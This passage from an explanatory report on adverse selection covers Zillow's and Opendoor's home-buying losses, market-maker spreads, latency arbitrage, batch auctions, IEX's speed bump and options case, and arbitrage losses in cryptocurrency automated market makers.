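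The write-down comes to about $31,000 for each home bought in the third quarter. The homes on offer to investors had an average asking price of $400,000, so the write-down was nearly 8% of a typical home's value. Zillow's average valuation error was probably smaller, because accounting rules make a company record expected losses on its inventory but not expected gains. The losses it expected in the fourth quarter were similar, at $29,000 to $32,000 for each home under contract, because Zillow had agreed to pay prices it now knew were too high.

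### Why Zillow overpaid

The labor shortage explains Zillow's delays better than its overpayment. *Zillow Closing Zillow Offers, Laying Off Staff* (Krechevsky, 2021) reports that revenue from homes was $1.2 billion, against a forecast of about $1.45 billion, mainly because Zillow could not renovate and resell homes fast enough. At Buchak and colleagues' figure of $700 a month, leaving a home empty for three more months would cost about $2,100. Even with interest and other costs, the total would be well short of $31,000. The delay did more harm by leaving Zillow with thousands of unsold homes when its price forecasts proved wrong.

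Barton's explanation, that prices were hard to forecast, could account for much more. A company that buys a home to resell has to predict its price a few months later. If its program forecasts that prices will keep rising by 1.5% a month and they stay flat, it will overvalue a home that takes 100 days to sell by about 5%, or $20,000 on a $400,000 home. Zillow could therefore lose money even if house prices did not fall. Buchak and colleagues point out that prices were rising in most markets in 2021, which should have helped anyone who owned many houses.

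They think informed sellers explain much of Zillow's loss. Homes were selling unusually fast. In June 2021, the typical home found a buyer within 30 days in about 67% of US metropolitan areas, up from 5% a year earlier. In their model, owners of good homes stop selling to instant buyers when the market moves this quickly. The argument is plausible, but the version of the paper that makes it dates from July 2022, after Zillow's exit, and the data behind the model end in 2018. The paper shows that adverse selection could have caused such losses, but it doesn't measure how much of Zillow's loss came from it.

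Zillow may also have overbid deliberately to buy more homes. It believed that only a large business would be profitable, and it kept expanding when other instant buyers seem to have cut back. Those companies faced the same housing market, so market conditions alone don't explain why Zillow did so badly. Zillow said it had offered sellers "a fair market price from the start". Its rapid growth doesn't disprove this, because many owners would also accept offers from a company whose program overvalued homes by mistake.

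These explanations overlap, because raising the offer has the same effect whether the company does it to gain volume or because it has misjudged the market. In the example with 100 homes, raising the offer from $262,000 to $270,000 triples the number of purchases, and all 40 extra homes are worse.

The public figures can't separate the causes much further, but Zillow's records of its offers probably could. If the homes it bought were worth less than its estimates, while homes whose owners turned it down sold for about what it had estimated, the cause would be adverse selection. If both groups fell short by the same amount, its forecasts were too high for the whole market. If its offers were high compared with its own estimates, it was paying extra to buy more homes. On present evidence, it is most likely that Zillow's forecasts were too optimistic, that it repeated the mistake across thousands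 of homes as it pushed for growth, and that owners with better alternatives made the results worse by declining its offers.

### Opendoor since 2021

Redfin, a property brokerage, closed its instant-buying program in 2022. Opendoor, the largest instant buyer in Buchak and colleagues' data, still buys homes but is not yet consistently profitable. The table combines figures from Opendoor's *Q4 2025 Open House* (2026), Opendoor's *Q1 2026 Open House* (2026), Real Estate News (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Opendoor Q3 2026* (2026). The number of homes bought in the first quarter of 2026 follows from the change in inventory.

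| Period | Homes bought | Homes sold | Listed over 120 days, at end of period | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 14,684 | 13,593 | 46% | $392 million |
| 2025 | 8,241 | 11,791 | 33% | $1,300 million |
| 2026, first quarter | about 2,470 | 1,921 | 10% | $173 million |
| 2026, second quarter | 4,378 | 2,339 | 9% | $162 million |
| 2026, third quarter | 4,865 | 2,728 | 18% | $218 million |

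Opendoor's 2025 loss makes the year look worse than it was, because $924 million of it came from paying off debt early. The company bought far fewer homes that year, only 1,169 in the third quarter, and then began to expand again under a new chief executive, Kaz Nejatian. He credited the early improvement to more accurate pricing, quicker resale and more careful selection of homes. By February 2026, Opendoor had sold or found buyers for over half the homes it bought in October 2025, and they were selling more than twice as fast as those bought in October 2024.

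Opendoor has also changed how it pays. Under its Cash Plus program, which made up 35% of weekly volume by February 2026, the seller receives some cash at once and may receive more when the home is resold. This ties up less of Opendoor's money and should reduce adverse selection. If the company in the earlier example pays $230,000 at once and later passes on whatever the home sells for above $260,000, the owner of a $320,000 home gets $290,000 in total and the owner of a $280,000 home gets $250,000. The company keeps $30,000 either way, so the seller bears the loss from a hidden defect. But sellers no longer know exactly how much they will get, and certainty is one of the main reasons to use an instant buyer.

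The third quarter of 2026 went less well. Mortgage rates rose quickly late in the quarter, and Opendoor's smaller rival Offerpad responded by buying fewer homes (Johansen, 2026, *What Offerpad Solutions (OPAD) Said on Its Q3 Earnings Call*). Opendoor bought more than in the previous quarter and ended with $2.57 billion of homes. It wrote down their value by $53 million, or about 2%, compared with Zillow's 8%. But the share of homes listed for over 120 days doubled, so further write-downs are possible. Opendoor blamed a slower housing market and admitted that it was behind on its plan to reach an adjusted profit by the end of the year. The slower market could explain the unsold homes, but so could a rise in the share of overpriced homes as Opendoor bought more.

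## Automated quotes on stock exchanges

Instant buyers hold a home for about three months and resell it for slightly more than they paid. A market maker does much the same with shares, usually far faster. It is a trader, now almost always a program, that continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one. The difference is its spread. In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, a federal appeals court ruling, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) gives the example of a market maker that offers to buy a share at $49.95 and sell it at $50.00. If it does both, it earns five cents, and its customers can trade at once instead of waiting for someone who wants the opposite trade.

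Market makers lose money to traders who know more about a company than they do. They also lose money on public news, because a faster trader can accept a quote before the market maker's program can change it.

### How informed traders create a spread

*Bid, Ask and Transaction Prices in a Specialist Market* (Glosten and Milgrom, 1985) showed that informed traders force a market maker to charge a spread even if it has no costs and makes no profit on average. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth $90 or $110, and one trader in five knows which. The other four trade for other reasons, such as needing cash, and are as likely to buy as to sell. The share is worth $100 on average, but a market maker that bought and sold at $100 would lose $10 to every informed trader and earn nothing from the rest.

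Now suppose 100 traders arrive when the share is worth $110. All 20 informed traders buy, and so do 40 of the other 80. If 100 traders arrive when it is worth $90, only 40 buy, and all of them are uninformed. So 60 out of every 100 buyers come when the share is worth $110, and the average value of a share that someone wants to buy is

0.6 × $110 + 0.4 × $90 = $102.

By the same reasoning, a share that someone wants to sell is worth $98 on average. A market maker that sells at $102 and buys at $98 breaks even, because it loses $8 to each informed trader and earns an average of $2 from each of the other traders, who are four times as numerous. Unlike most people in the company-purchase game, it has worked out what an acceptance would reveal before setting its prices.

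If a fraction m of traders are informed, the break-even prices are $100 − ($10 × m) and $100 + ($10 × m). More generally, when the two values are equally likely, the spread equals m times the difference between them.

| Informed traders | Market maker buys at | Market maker sells at | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $99.50 | $100.50 | $1 |
| 20% | $98 | $102 | $4 |
| 40% | $96 | $104 | $8 |
| 60% | $94 | $106 | $12 |

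Real spreads are much narrower because there is usually less to know. The five-cent spread in Rosenbaum's example would cover the losses if 5% of traders were informed and the two possible values were $1 apart.

A wider spread reduces a market maker's loss to each informed trader and raises its income from everyone else. *Dynamic Adverse Selection and Liquidity* (2022) quotes an early statement of this idea, that a market maker survives only if it earns more from people who need to trade than it loses to people with information. But the people who need to trade can also leave. Suppose half the uninformed traders will pay up to $2.50 to trade at once, and the other half up to $4. If 20% of all traders are informed, each uninformed trader pays $2 and everyone trades. If the informed share rises to 30%, the cost rises to $3 and the first half leave. Informed traders then make up 30 of every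 65 remaining traders, which pushes the cost to about $4.60. The other half then leave too, and the market closes for the same reason as Akerlof's used-car market.

The market maker should also update its estimate of the share's value after each trade. After one purchase at $102, it should put the chance that the share is worth $110 at 60%, which makes its new break-even bid $100 and its ask about $103.85. A run of purchases moves the quotes towards $110, even if the buyer has worked out the program's rule and is trying to mislead it. When many traders are informed, the spread starts wide but narrows sooner, because each trade reveals more.

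In this model everyone trades one share at a time. *Price, Trade Size, and Information in Securities Markets* (Easley and O'Hara, 1987) explains that a larger order moves the price because it changes what the market maker believes about the share's value. Albert Kyle had expressed this as a formula in 1985. In Kyle's model, the market maker sees only the total of all orders, which combines an informed trader's order with random ones, and raises the price by a fixed amount for each extra share bought. That amount is the standard deviation of the share's value divided by twice the standard deviation of the random orders. If these are $10 and 1,000 shares, each share bought adds half a cent to the price. An informed trader who knows that the share is worth $10 more than the current price then buys 1,000 shares, which moves the price by $5 on average. Buying more would reduce the trader's profit,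 because it would raise the price of every share in the order. The random orders conceal the informed trader's order, so more uninformed trading makes the market cheaper for everyone to use.

### How fast traders exploit public news

A market maker can lose money even when nobody has private information. The same share trades on many exchanges, and Rosenbaum notes that information takes between 185 and 341 microseconds (millionths of a second) to travel between the exchanges' data centers in New Jersey. When the price rises on one exchange, the market maker's offer on another is out of date (a "stale quote") until its program reacts and its cancellation arrives. A faster trader can buy the share at the old price and resell it at the new one with almost no risk, which is called latency arbitrage or "sniping". Cryptocurrency pools that set prices by formula are even more exposed, because they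 don't react to outside news at all.

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2013), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchanges. Exchanges process messages one at a time in order of arrival, so one message has to come first even if every firm is equally fast. The market maker sends one message to cancel an outdated quote while each of its rivals sends one to accept it, so a rival will probably be first.

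A simplified version of their model shows the cost. Suppose five equally fast firms follow a share. One of them quotes prices h cents above and below its value, and the other four wait to snipe. Ten ordinary investors trade between one news item and the next, and each item moves the value by 11 cents. The market maker earns 10h cents from the investors. When news arrives, it loses the race four times out of five, and each defeat costs it 11 − h cents. It could also give up quoting and become a sniper itself, which would earn it a fifth of 11 − h. Quoting is therefore worthwhile only if

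10h − (4/5)(11 − h) is at least (1/5)(11 − h).

The smallest h that satisfies this is 1 cent, so investors face a two-cent spread even though everyone has the same information. The number of firms doesn't affect h. With ten firms instead of five, the market maker loses more races but would also win fewer as a sniper. Competition among snipers doesn't reduce what investors pay, because firms compete by spending more on speed.

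The researchers tested this on two linked securities, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index that trades in Chicago and a fund that tracks the same index and trades near New York. Over a minute or an hour, the two prices move together almost perfectly. Over a millisecond, they hardly move together at all, because news of a change in one takes several milliseconds to reach the other. From 2005 to 2011, the median time a trader had to profit from a gap between the prices fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the profit available per opportunity stayed about the same. The researchers estimated the total profit available from this one pair at roughly $75 million a year. Gaining speed was also expensive. Romero (2015), in *The Need for (Trading) Speed*, mentions a private cable project between Chicago and New York in 2010 that cost about $300 million and saved about three milliseconds on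 the round trip.

The shrinking windows and steady profits fit the model well, but they don't measure how much ordinary investors lose, because prices alone are not enough to tell who was racing or how often the market maker cancelled in time.

### Races in London exchange messages

Ordinary market data record only orders that succeed. For *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) obtained the messages between traders and the London Stock Exchange, which also include failed attempts. According to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, the sample contains 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in autumn 2015 and covers every stock in the FTSE 350.

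These records show a failed order when a firm tries to accept a quote that is already gone, and a failed cancellation when a market maker tries to cancel a quote too late. The researchers could therefore identify races, in which several firms tried to act on the same quote at almost the same moment and at least one succeeded and at least one failed.

For the 100 largest companies, Aquilina and colleagues found about one race a minute per stock. Races most often lasted 5 to 10 microseconds, and they accounted for about 20% of all trading volume. Six firms had more than 80% of both wins and losses, so the fastest firms were mostly racing each other.

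An average race is worth only about half a tick, the smallest step by which a price can change, but there are so many races that the sums add up. The researchers estimate that races account for about a third of the effective spread, which measures what investors actually pay to trade relative to the midpoint between the quotes. They estimate the cost at about half a basis point, or $5 for every $100,000 traded, and calculate that a market design without latency arbitrage would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

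The study's best-known figure, about $5 billion a year in equity markets worldwide, is less certain than the London results because it extends the findings from one exchange to many others. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority published an earlier version, *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2020), and Rosenbaum's ruling cites the regulator as its source for a loss of around $5 billion. The case was about US options, which the study did not cover.

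The cost to an individual investor is small. The study's finding that speed explains a large part of the spread is more important. In the Glosten-Milgrom model, adverse selection falls only with fewer informed traders or better information, but an exchange can reduce sniping by changing its rules.

### Frequent batch auctions

Budish, Cramton and Shim propose replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions, in which the exchange collects orders for a short interval and then executes them together at a single price. *Optimal Rebate Design* (2025) describes this as the price at which the most shares can trade. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) explains that if traders want more shares at that price than are available, each gets a proportional part of its order, so arriving a microsecond earlier brings no benefit. The 2013 draft of the proposal suggests an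 interval of one second, and the version published in 2015 suggests a tenth of a second.

Batching gives the market maker time to cancel. If snipers are 0.1 milliseconds faster and auctions take place every 100 milliseconds, the market maker has too little time to cancel only when news arrives in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, which is true of about one item in a thousand. Even then it loses little. Suppose it has offered shares at $50.00 and news makes them worth $50.10. On a continuous exchange, the first sniper to arrive pays $50.00. In a batch auction, several snipers compete for the same shares and bid the price up to almost $50.10.

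This competition depends on several traders having the same information. If only one trader knows that a share is worth $110, that trader has nobody to outbid, so batching does much less to reduce the losses that Glosten and Milgrom describe.

If the interval between auctions is too short, faster traders still have an advantage, and if it is too long, investors have to wait while prices elsewhere change. Someone who wants to buy one share and sell another at the same moment may complete only one of the two trades. *Clearing time randomization and transaction fees for auction market design* (2024) lists several variations, including auctions of random length, which make it hard to time an order for the last microsecond, and a design that lets traders switch between continuous and periodic trading.

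Most exchanges already hold a batch auction when they open, as Chicago Booth points out. In Europe, Cboe, Turquoise and others also run periodic auctions during the day, alongside continuous trading. These auctions grew after a 2018 reform of European Union trading rules capped "dark" trading, in which buyers and sellers do not display their orders. That growth led the European Securities and Markets Authority to review them. Their popularity is weak evidence that batching protects market makers, because many users may have wanted a substitute for dark trading.

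According to *Minimalist Market Design* (2024), no major exchange has replaced continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. One reason may be that exchanges earn money from traders' race for speed. a16z crypto, summarizing a talk by Budish, reports that modern exchanges make their money from data and speed rather than from trading fees. An exchange that removed the advantage of speed would lose some of that income, while much of the benefit would go to investors.

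### Speed bumps and automatic repricing

The US exchange IEX delays every incoming order by 350 microseconds by sending it through a 38-mile coil of fiber-optic cable. On its own, this "speed bump" would not help a market maker, because it delays the market maker's cancellation of an outdated quote as much as the sniper's order, so whichever would have arrived first still does.

IEX avoids this problem by changing the quotes itself. Price data from other exchanges reach its computers without passing through the coil. If a price moves on an exchange 200 microseconds away, IEX receives the new price after 200 microseconds, but a sniper who reacts instantly at that exchange needs at least 550 microseconds to reach the stale quote. IEX's software therefore has 350 microseconds to recognize that the price is about to change and move the quote. A market maker that chooses the right type of order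 no longer needs to be fast, because the exchange moves its quote automatically.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) let IEX use this method for publicly displayed share orders in 2020. Citadel Securities, a large market maker and high-speed trader, sued, but a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the decision in 2022. IEX had shown that 24% of its trading took place during the 0.007% of the trading day, about 1.6 seconds, when its software detected an imminent price change. Trading naturally increases when there is news, but the court thought traders could place so many orders in such brief moments only through luck or very fast technology. The figure is good evidence that snipers were active, but it doesn't measure how much investors gained from the repricing.

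IEX remains a fairly small exchange. Its share of US equity trading was about 3% according to the ruling in the later options case. Data from OCC (2026), a clearing house, put it above 4% in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8.5% if only trading on exchanges is counted. Over ten years, IEX's protection has attracted some business but has not forced larger exchanges to copy it.

### The dispute over options

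In January 2025, IEX asked the SEC for permission to extend the method to options, contracts that give the holder the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a certain date. Stale quotes are a bigger problem in options because US exchanges list about 1.5 million of them, compared with about 11,000 shares, and a change in one share price may require a market maker to update hundreds or thousands of quotes. Ordinary investors rarely want to trade the same option at the same time, so market makers supply more than 99% of open orders and quotes.

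IEX's software monitors quotes on 11 other exchanges for signs that an option's price is about to change. When it predicts that the price will move against a market maker that has signed up for protection, it cancels that firm's quote or moves it to the predicted price. The SEC approved the plan in September 2025, and Citadel went to court again.

Citadel objected that nobody had measured latency arbitrage in options. The SEC relied largely on letters from market makers. One market maker said it spent at least $10 million a year to reduce its losses to snipers. Another, Volant Trading, said the cost of keeping up had driven it out of the business. IEX added that spreads in options had almost doubled in ten years while the number of market makers had fallen. These firms stood to gain from the new rule, and spreads may have widened for other reasons, but Citadel offered no evidence that the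 problem did not exist.

The repricing is also one-sided. According to Bloomberg Law's *Citadel Challenge to IEX Options Venue Draws 11th Cir. Scrutiny* (2026), Citadel's lawyer told the court that the rule "discriminated in favor of one sophisticated set of market participants." Suppose an investor sends an order to buy an option that a market maker offers at $2.00. If the option's value rises to $2.10 while the order is on its way, IEX may withdraw the offer. If its value falls to $1.90, the investor still pays $2.00. When the value changes in this window, the rule moves the adverse selection from the market maker to the investor. Brokers can't easily avoid IEX, because they generally have to send an order to whichever exchange displays the best price.

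How much this matters depends on how often ordinary orders arrive when the repricing affects quotes. IEX calculated that this would happen for less than 0.001% of the trading day on average, or under a quarter of a second, although for some options it reaches 0.2%, about 47 seconds. Citadel argued that the SEC should count orders instead of time, because ordinary investors may also trade most when the share price is moving. The SEC replied that a count of orders would be misleading, since a tool that stops snipers is bound to leave many orders unfilled. Both points are reasonable, and a count that separated fast traders from ordinary investors would have been better evidence than either measure. However, Citadel did not show that ordinary orders cluster in the microseconds when the repricing affects quotes.

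On May 29, 2026, the appeals court rejected all of Citadel's arguments. Rosenbaum wrote that the extra protection was a fair return for a market maker's duty to quote continuously, and that narrower spreads and larger quotes would benefit other investors. She also rejected the claim that market makers could back out of agreed trades, because an order cannot match a quote until it has passed through the coil. Other exchanges already offer cruder protection, such as canceling a market maker's quotes after an unusual number of trades, which may remove its quotes for every option on a share. The court only had to decide whether the SEC had acted reasonably, a standard that favors the regulator, and not whether the design would work.

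IEX Options opened on October 2, 2026, and IEX's *Trading Hours and Holidays* gives a tentative schedule for adding options in six stages that month. IEX expects market makers to use the repricing tool only for some quotes, depending on the risk. It will then be possible to compare quotes with and without the tool, which could not be done when the SEC approved the plan. If sniping is a large part of the cost of quoting options, spreads should narrow where market makers use the tool, and investors' orders should not fail noticeably more often.

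## Automated market makers in cryptocurrency

A market maker on a stock exchange tries to cancel its quotes when news makes them stale. Many cryptocurrency exchanges instead rely on an automated market maker, a simpler program that calculates a price from the coins it holds and changes that price only when someone trades with it. If the coin becomes more expensive elsewhere, the program keeps selling below the market price until an arbitrageur, a trader who profits from price differences between markets, has bought enough to raise its price to match.

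Automated market makers are programs that run on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers that can also execute code. Anyone can deposit coins in a program's pool and become a "liquidity provider", who gets a share of the trading fees and bears a share of the losses. Uniswap, the best-known family of such pools, has handled more than $4.4 trillion of trades.

### A constant-product pool

The most common design is a pool that holds two coins and accepts any trade that leaves the product of the two amounts unchanged. Suppose a pool holds 10 ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, and $20,000 in USDC, a coin worth one dollar. The product is 200,000, and the price for a very small trade is 20,000/10, or $2,000. Larger orders cost more per coin. Someone who buys one ether leaves nine in the pool, so the pool must end up with 200,000/9, or $22,222, in USDC. The buyer pays the difference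 of $2,222.

Now the price on other exchanges rises to $2,200. An arbitrageur buys ether from the pool until the pool's price is also $2,200, at which point the pool holds about 9.535 ether and $20,976. The arbitrageur has paid $976 for 0.465 ether, an average of $2,098 per ether, and sells it elsewhere for $1,024, gaining about $48 before fees. If the pool charges a 0.3% fee, the gain is still about $45.

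### Loss-versus-rebalancing

*Automated Market Making and Loss-Versus-Rebalancing* (Milionis, Moallemi and colleagues, 2022) measures this loss by comparing the pool with an imaginary portfolio. The portfolio starts with the same coins and always holds as much ether as the pool, but it trades at the outside price. When ether rises to $2,200, both sell 0.465 ether, but the portfolio receives $1,024 and the pool receives $976. The $48 difference is the pool's "loss-versus-rebalancing", and it equals the arbitrageur's gain.

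For small price changes, the loss follows a simple formula. Let P be the price, x the amount of ether in the pool and k the fixed product. Since the pool's dollars always equal xP, k equals x²P, so x = √(k/P). The pool's total value V is 2xP, half in ether and half in dollars. If the price rises by a small fraction r, the square root means that the pool sells a fraction r/2 of its ether. It sells at prices that climb steadily from the old level to the new one, so on average it gets rP/2 less per coin than the new price. The loss is therefore

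(x × r/2) × (P × r/2) = xPr²/4 = Vr²/8.

The pool loses the same amount when the price falls, because r is squared. Over many small moves, the average of r² per day is the variance of daily returns, so the pool loses an eighth of the variance each day as a share of its value. If volatility (the standard deviation of returns) is 5% a day, the daily loss is 0.05²/8, or about 0.03%, and doubling the volatility would quadruple it. At 5% volatility, the $40,000 pool in the example would lose $12.50 a day, or about 11% of its value over a year. With a 0.3% fee, it would need daily trades worth roughly a tenth of its value to offset the loss.

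The formula assumes that arbitrageurs trade continuously and pay no fees. In practice, they trade only when a new block of transactions is added to the blockchain, every 12 seconds on Ethereum, and only when the price gap is larger than the fee. *Automated Market Making and Arbitrage Profits in the Presence of Fees* (Milionis, Moallemi and Roughgarden, 2023) shows that when fees are low and blocks are frequent, arbitrage profits equal the formula's prediction multiplied by the share of the time that a profitable trade exists. If arriving arbitrageurs find one a quarter of the time, they make a quarter of what the formula predicts.

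### Why "impermanent loss" can be misleading

Liquidity providers often use an older measure, impermanent loss, which compares the pool's value with the value of the original coins if they had been kept. After the rise to $2,200, the original coins would be worth $42,000 and the pool $41,952, so both measures give a loss of $48.

Impermanent loss and loss-versus-rebalancing differ once the price moves again. Suppose ether falls back to $2,000. An arbitrageur buys 0.465 ether elsewhere for $931 and sells it to the pool for $976, gaining another $45. The pool again holds 10 ether and $20,000, so its impermanent loss is zero. Its loss-versus-rebalancing is $93, which equals the arbitrageurs' total profit. The imaginary portfolio would have earned that $93 by selling 0.465 ether at $2,200 and buying it back at $2,000, whereas the pool sold and bought back the same amount at the same average price.

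Impermanent loss also includes gains and losses from the price of ether itself, which can hide how well a pool does as a market maker. Milionis and colleagues studied the ether–USDC pool on Uniswap v2 from August 2021 to July 2022. Its providers lost money at a rate of 6.2% a year because ether fell, but they gained 9% once the effect of ether's price was removed minute by minute. Price changes accounted for 99.991% of the variance in their returns.

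### Whether fees cover the losses

Other researchers have compared fees with arbitrage losses in different ways. Fritsch and Canidio (2024), in *Measuring Arbitrage Losses and Profitability of AMM Liquidity*, simulated a pool that trades only with arbitrageurs, who at every block bring its price into line with the price on Binance, a large conventional exchange. They then compared its losses with the fees real pools had collected. Bichuch and Feinstein (2025), in *The Price of Liquidity*, instead valued the imaginary portfolio's trades at the pool's own price at the end of each block.

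Sadeghi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All LPs Are Equal*, used actual trades. They used Binance prices 15 seconds after each trade to value what the pool received, including the fee, and what it gave up. Four of the five researchers work for Uniswap's developer, which had little to gain from unfavorable results.

The table shows results for ether–USDC pools on Ethereum, except where it says otherwise.

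| Study | Pool and fee | Period | Result for liquidity providers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milionis and colleagues | v2, 0.3% | Aug 2021–Jul 2022 | Fees exceeded losses by about 8% of the pool's value a year |
| Fritsch and Canidio | v3, 0.05% | 2022–2023 | Fees were about 80% of losses |
| Fritsch and Canidio | Most-traded v2 pools, 0.3% | 2023 | Fees were about three times losses |
| Bichuch and Feinstein | v3, 0.05% | 2023–2024 | Fees were about 3% higher than losses |
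| Sadeghi and colleagues | v2, 0.3% | Feb–Nov 2025 | Gain of $0.9 million, or $932 per $1 million traded |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | v3, 0.05% | Feb–Nov 2025 | Loss of $5.4 million, or $115 per $1 million traded |
| Sadeghi and colleagues | v4, 0.05% | Feb–Nov 2025 | Loss of $3.1 million, or $303 per $1 million traded |

Bichuch and Feinstein's result is the most favorable for the v3 pool, probably in part because they use the pool's own price. Arbitrageurs stop trading when the gap between that price and the outside price is smaller than the fee, so the pool's price lags behind and the loss looks smaller.

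The old v2 pools do surprisingly well compared with later versions. From v3 onwards, providers can choose the range of prices at which their coins are available, but this doesn't explain the difference, because a narrow range raises fees and arbitrage losses per dollar deposited in the same proportion. Competition between providers may explain it. Some now add coins just before a large order and withdraw them straight afterwards, which earns them part of the fee with little exposure to later price changes. Providers who leave their coins in the pool get a smaller share of the good trades and still face the arbitrageurs. In the v3 pool in the table, these passive providers lost $151 per $1 million traded, compared with $115 for all providers together. They lost money in all 21 of the v3 and v4 pools with a 0.05% fee that Sadeghi and colleagues examined, though for many of those pools the margin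 of error includes zero.

The arbitrageurs' side of these trades is harder to see because they resell the coins on private exchanges. Wu, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability*, identified likely arbitrage trades on Ethereum by signs such as being the first trade in a pool in a block, and estimated the resale prices from Binance data. From August 2023 to March 2025, 19 firms made $233.8 million from 7.2 million trades, or about $32 a trade, before paying for an early place in the block. Three of the firms made about three-quarters of the total.

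### Higher fees in volatile markets

Arbitrage losses rise with the square of volatility, so a fixed fee that is about right on an ordinary day is too low when volatility is high. The obvious remedy is a fee that rises with volatility.

Fees discourage arbitrage. *From Impermanent Loss to Sustainable Gain* (2026) describes a small test with two $3,000 pools that only the researchers' own arbitrage program could use. The program made up to 45 MATIC (the coin of the Polygon blockchain) from the pool without a fee and 36 from the pool that charged 0.03%. But adjusting the fee seems to add little. In simulations for *Optimal Dynamic Fees for Automated Market Makers* (2026), the best variable fee earned more than the best fixed fee by 0.057% of the pool's value a year, or about $23 on a $40,000 pool. A simple rule linking the fee to volatility captured most of this gain, which came mainly from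 periods of unusually high or low volatility.

Shorter intervals between blocks also help, because prices have less time to diverge. Fritsch and Canidio estimated that cutting the interval from 12 seconds to a tenth of a second would reduce losses by 20% to 70%, depending on the coins. Arbitrum produces about four blocks a second, yet its v3 ether–USDC pool with a 0.05% fee still lost $4.5 million in Sadeghi and colleagues' data.

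### Making arbitrageurs compete

A pool can also charge arbitrageurs for the opportunity to trade. If several must bid for the $48 gain in the first example, competition should push up the bids and return most of the gain to the liquidity providers, just as competing snipers bid up the price in a batch auction of shares.

CoW AMM does this by trading in batches. When the pool's price is out of date, professional traders called solvers bid to correct it. The one offering the pool the largest surplus wins, according to Blockworks' *CoW DAO sets up MEV-capturing AMM for liquidity providers*. CoW DAO, the operator, reports in *CoW AMM* that its pools hold close to 5% more value than comparable ones and have captured over $100,000 for providers. Even if the comparison is fair, the amount captured is tiny next to the $233.8 million that arbitrageurs made on Ethereum.

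Angstrom, which runs on Uniswap v4, also treats all trades in a block equally, according to *Introducing Angstrom*, and pays its liquidity providers the proceeds of an auction held in each block. It has attracted little money. Data from DefiLlama show that its deposits peaked at $11.4 million in May 2026 and had fallen to about $1.1 million by November.

A pool can sell the right to trade first for a longer period instead of auctioning each trade. *am-AMM* (2024) proposes a design in which the highest bidder becomes the pool's manager and pays rent to the liquidity providers. The manager sets the trading fee, keeps the income from it and can trade without paying it. A manager who expected to make $12.50 a day from arbitrage would be willing to pay about that much in extra rent. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, such a pool attracts more deposits than any pool with a fixed fee.

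Arbitrum's Timeboost scheme has auctioned early access to the whole network since April 2025. The updated version of *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* (2025) covers 494,608 auctions over the first year, and three firms won more than 99.74% of them. The two largest users, Selini Capital and Wintermute, mostly used their early access for arbitrage against conventional exchanges. *TimeBoost* (2025) examined 43,248 rounds and also found that this kind of arbitrage dominated.

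The auction revenue goes to the organization that governs Arbitrum, while liquidity providers bear the losses from arbitrage. Selini and Wintermute increasingly buy access from a third firm, Kairos, instead of bidding against it, and this weaker competition lowers the revenue. A pool that auctioned its own trades could pay its providers directly, but its revenue would also suffer if only a few firms could bid.

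### Pools that update their own quotes

The most commercially successful remedy has been to give up the passive formula. In a proprietary automated market maker, one firm supplies all the coins and changes its quotes without waiting for a trade, as a market maker on a stock exchange does.

*Active Liquidity On Chain* (Solmaz, Heimbach and Milionis, 2026) tracked these private pools on three blockchains, Solana, Base and Monad, from September 2025 to August 2026. On Solana, the private pools handled an average of $1.12 billion a day in the main currency pair, compared with $292 million for ordinary pools. They can update their quotes often because changing a quote takes far less computation than a trade. Tessera, the largest on Base, stores one central price and one spread and calculates all its other quotes from them.

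The researchers compared each trade with the outside price two seconds later. They also estimated what ordinary customers pay, using trades made while the outside price was barely moving. All figures are in dollars per $1 million traded, and operating costs have not been subtracted from the private pools' gains.

| Blockchain | Ordinary pools' result | Private pools' result | Customer's cost, ordinary pool | Customer's cost, private pool |
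|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solana | −$22 | +$37 | $259 | $26 |
| Base | −$62 | +$119 | $138 | $126 |
| Monad | −$206 | +$169 | $860 | $162 |

Private pools therefore made money while charging ordinary customers less, though the saving on Base was small. Speed is only part of the reason, because Tessera also adds surcharges. These depend on who is trading, how old its quote is and how much the trader has paid for an early place in the block, since a large payment is a sign of arbitrage. On trades that involved no other pool, Tessera earned $129 per $1 million with the surcharges and would have lost about $100 without them. Pools that use a formula open to everyone on the same terms can't distinguish between customers in this way.

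Private pools can also exploit the routing services that customers often trade through. These services read the quotes of many pools and send the order to the cheapest. Tessera lowers its fee near the end of each block, when routers read its quotes, and raises it early in the next block, when many orders arrive. Only 39% of trades got the quoted terms, and the average shortfall, weighted by volume, was $56 per $1 million. A router that always picks the best quote is especially likely to pick one that will worsen before the trade executes. Solmaz and colleagues suggest that routers check every pool's price within the transaction, which would leave no time for the quote to change.

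None of this helps people who deposit coins in public pools, and it may hurt them. On Solana, trades made while prices were barely moving accounted for 32% of private pools' volume but only 9% of public pools'. If low prices draw ordinary customers to private pools, public pools are left with a higher proportion of arbitrageurs and could unravel like Akerlof's used-car market. The data don't show how much of the difference this explains. Arbitrageurs also buy from whichever kind of pool is cheaper and sell to the other in a single transaction. The private pool has usually updated its price by then, so the public pool takes the loss.

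A public pool could copy part of the private pools' method by taking its price from an outside data feed. *Oracle-Parametrized Constant Function Market Makers* (2026) concludes that a fast, reliable feed would greatly reduce losses from stale prices and let the pool offer larger amounts near the market price. The feed costs money to maintain, and a wrong price would expose the whole pool. It also doesn't protect against traders who can predict the next price move, and those traders could buy more from the pool before its price moved.

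## Two trading programs undone by their own behaviour

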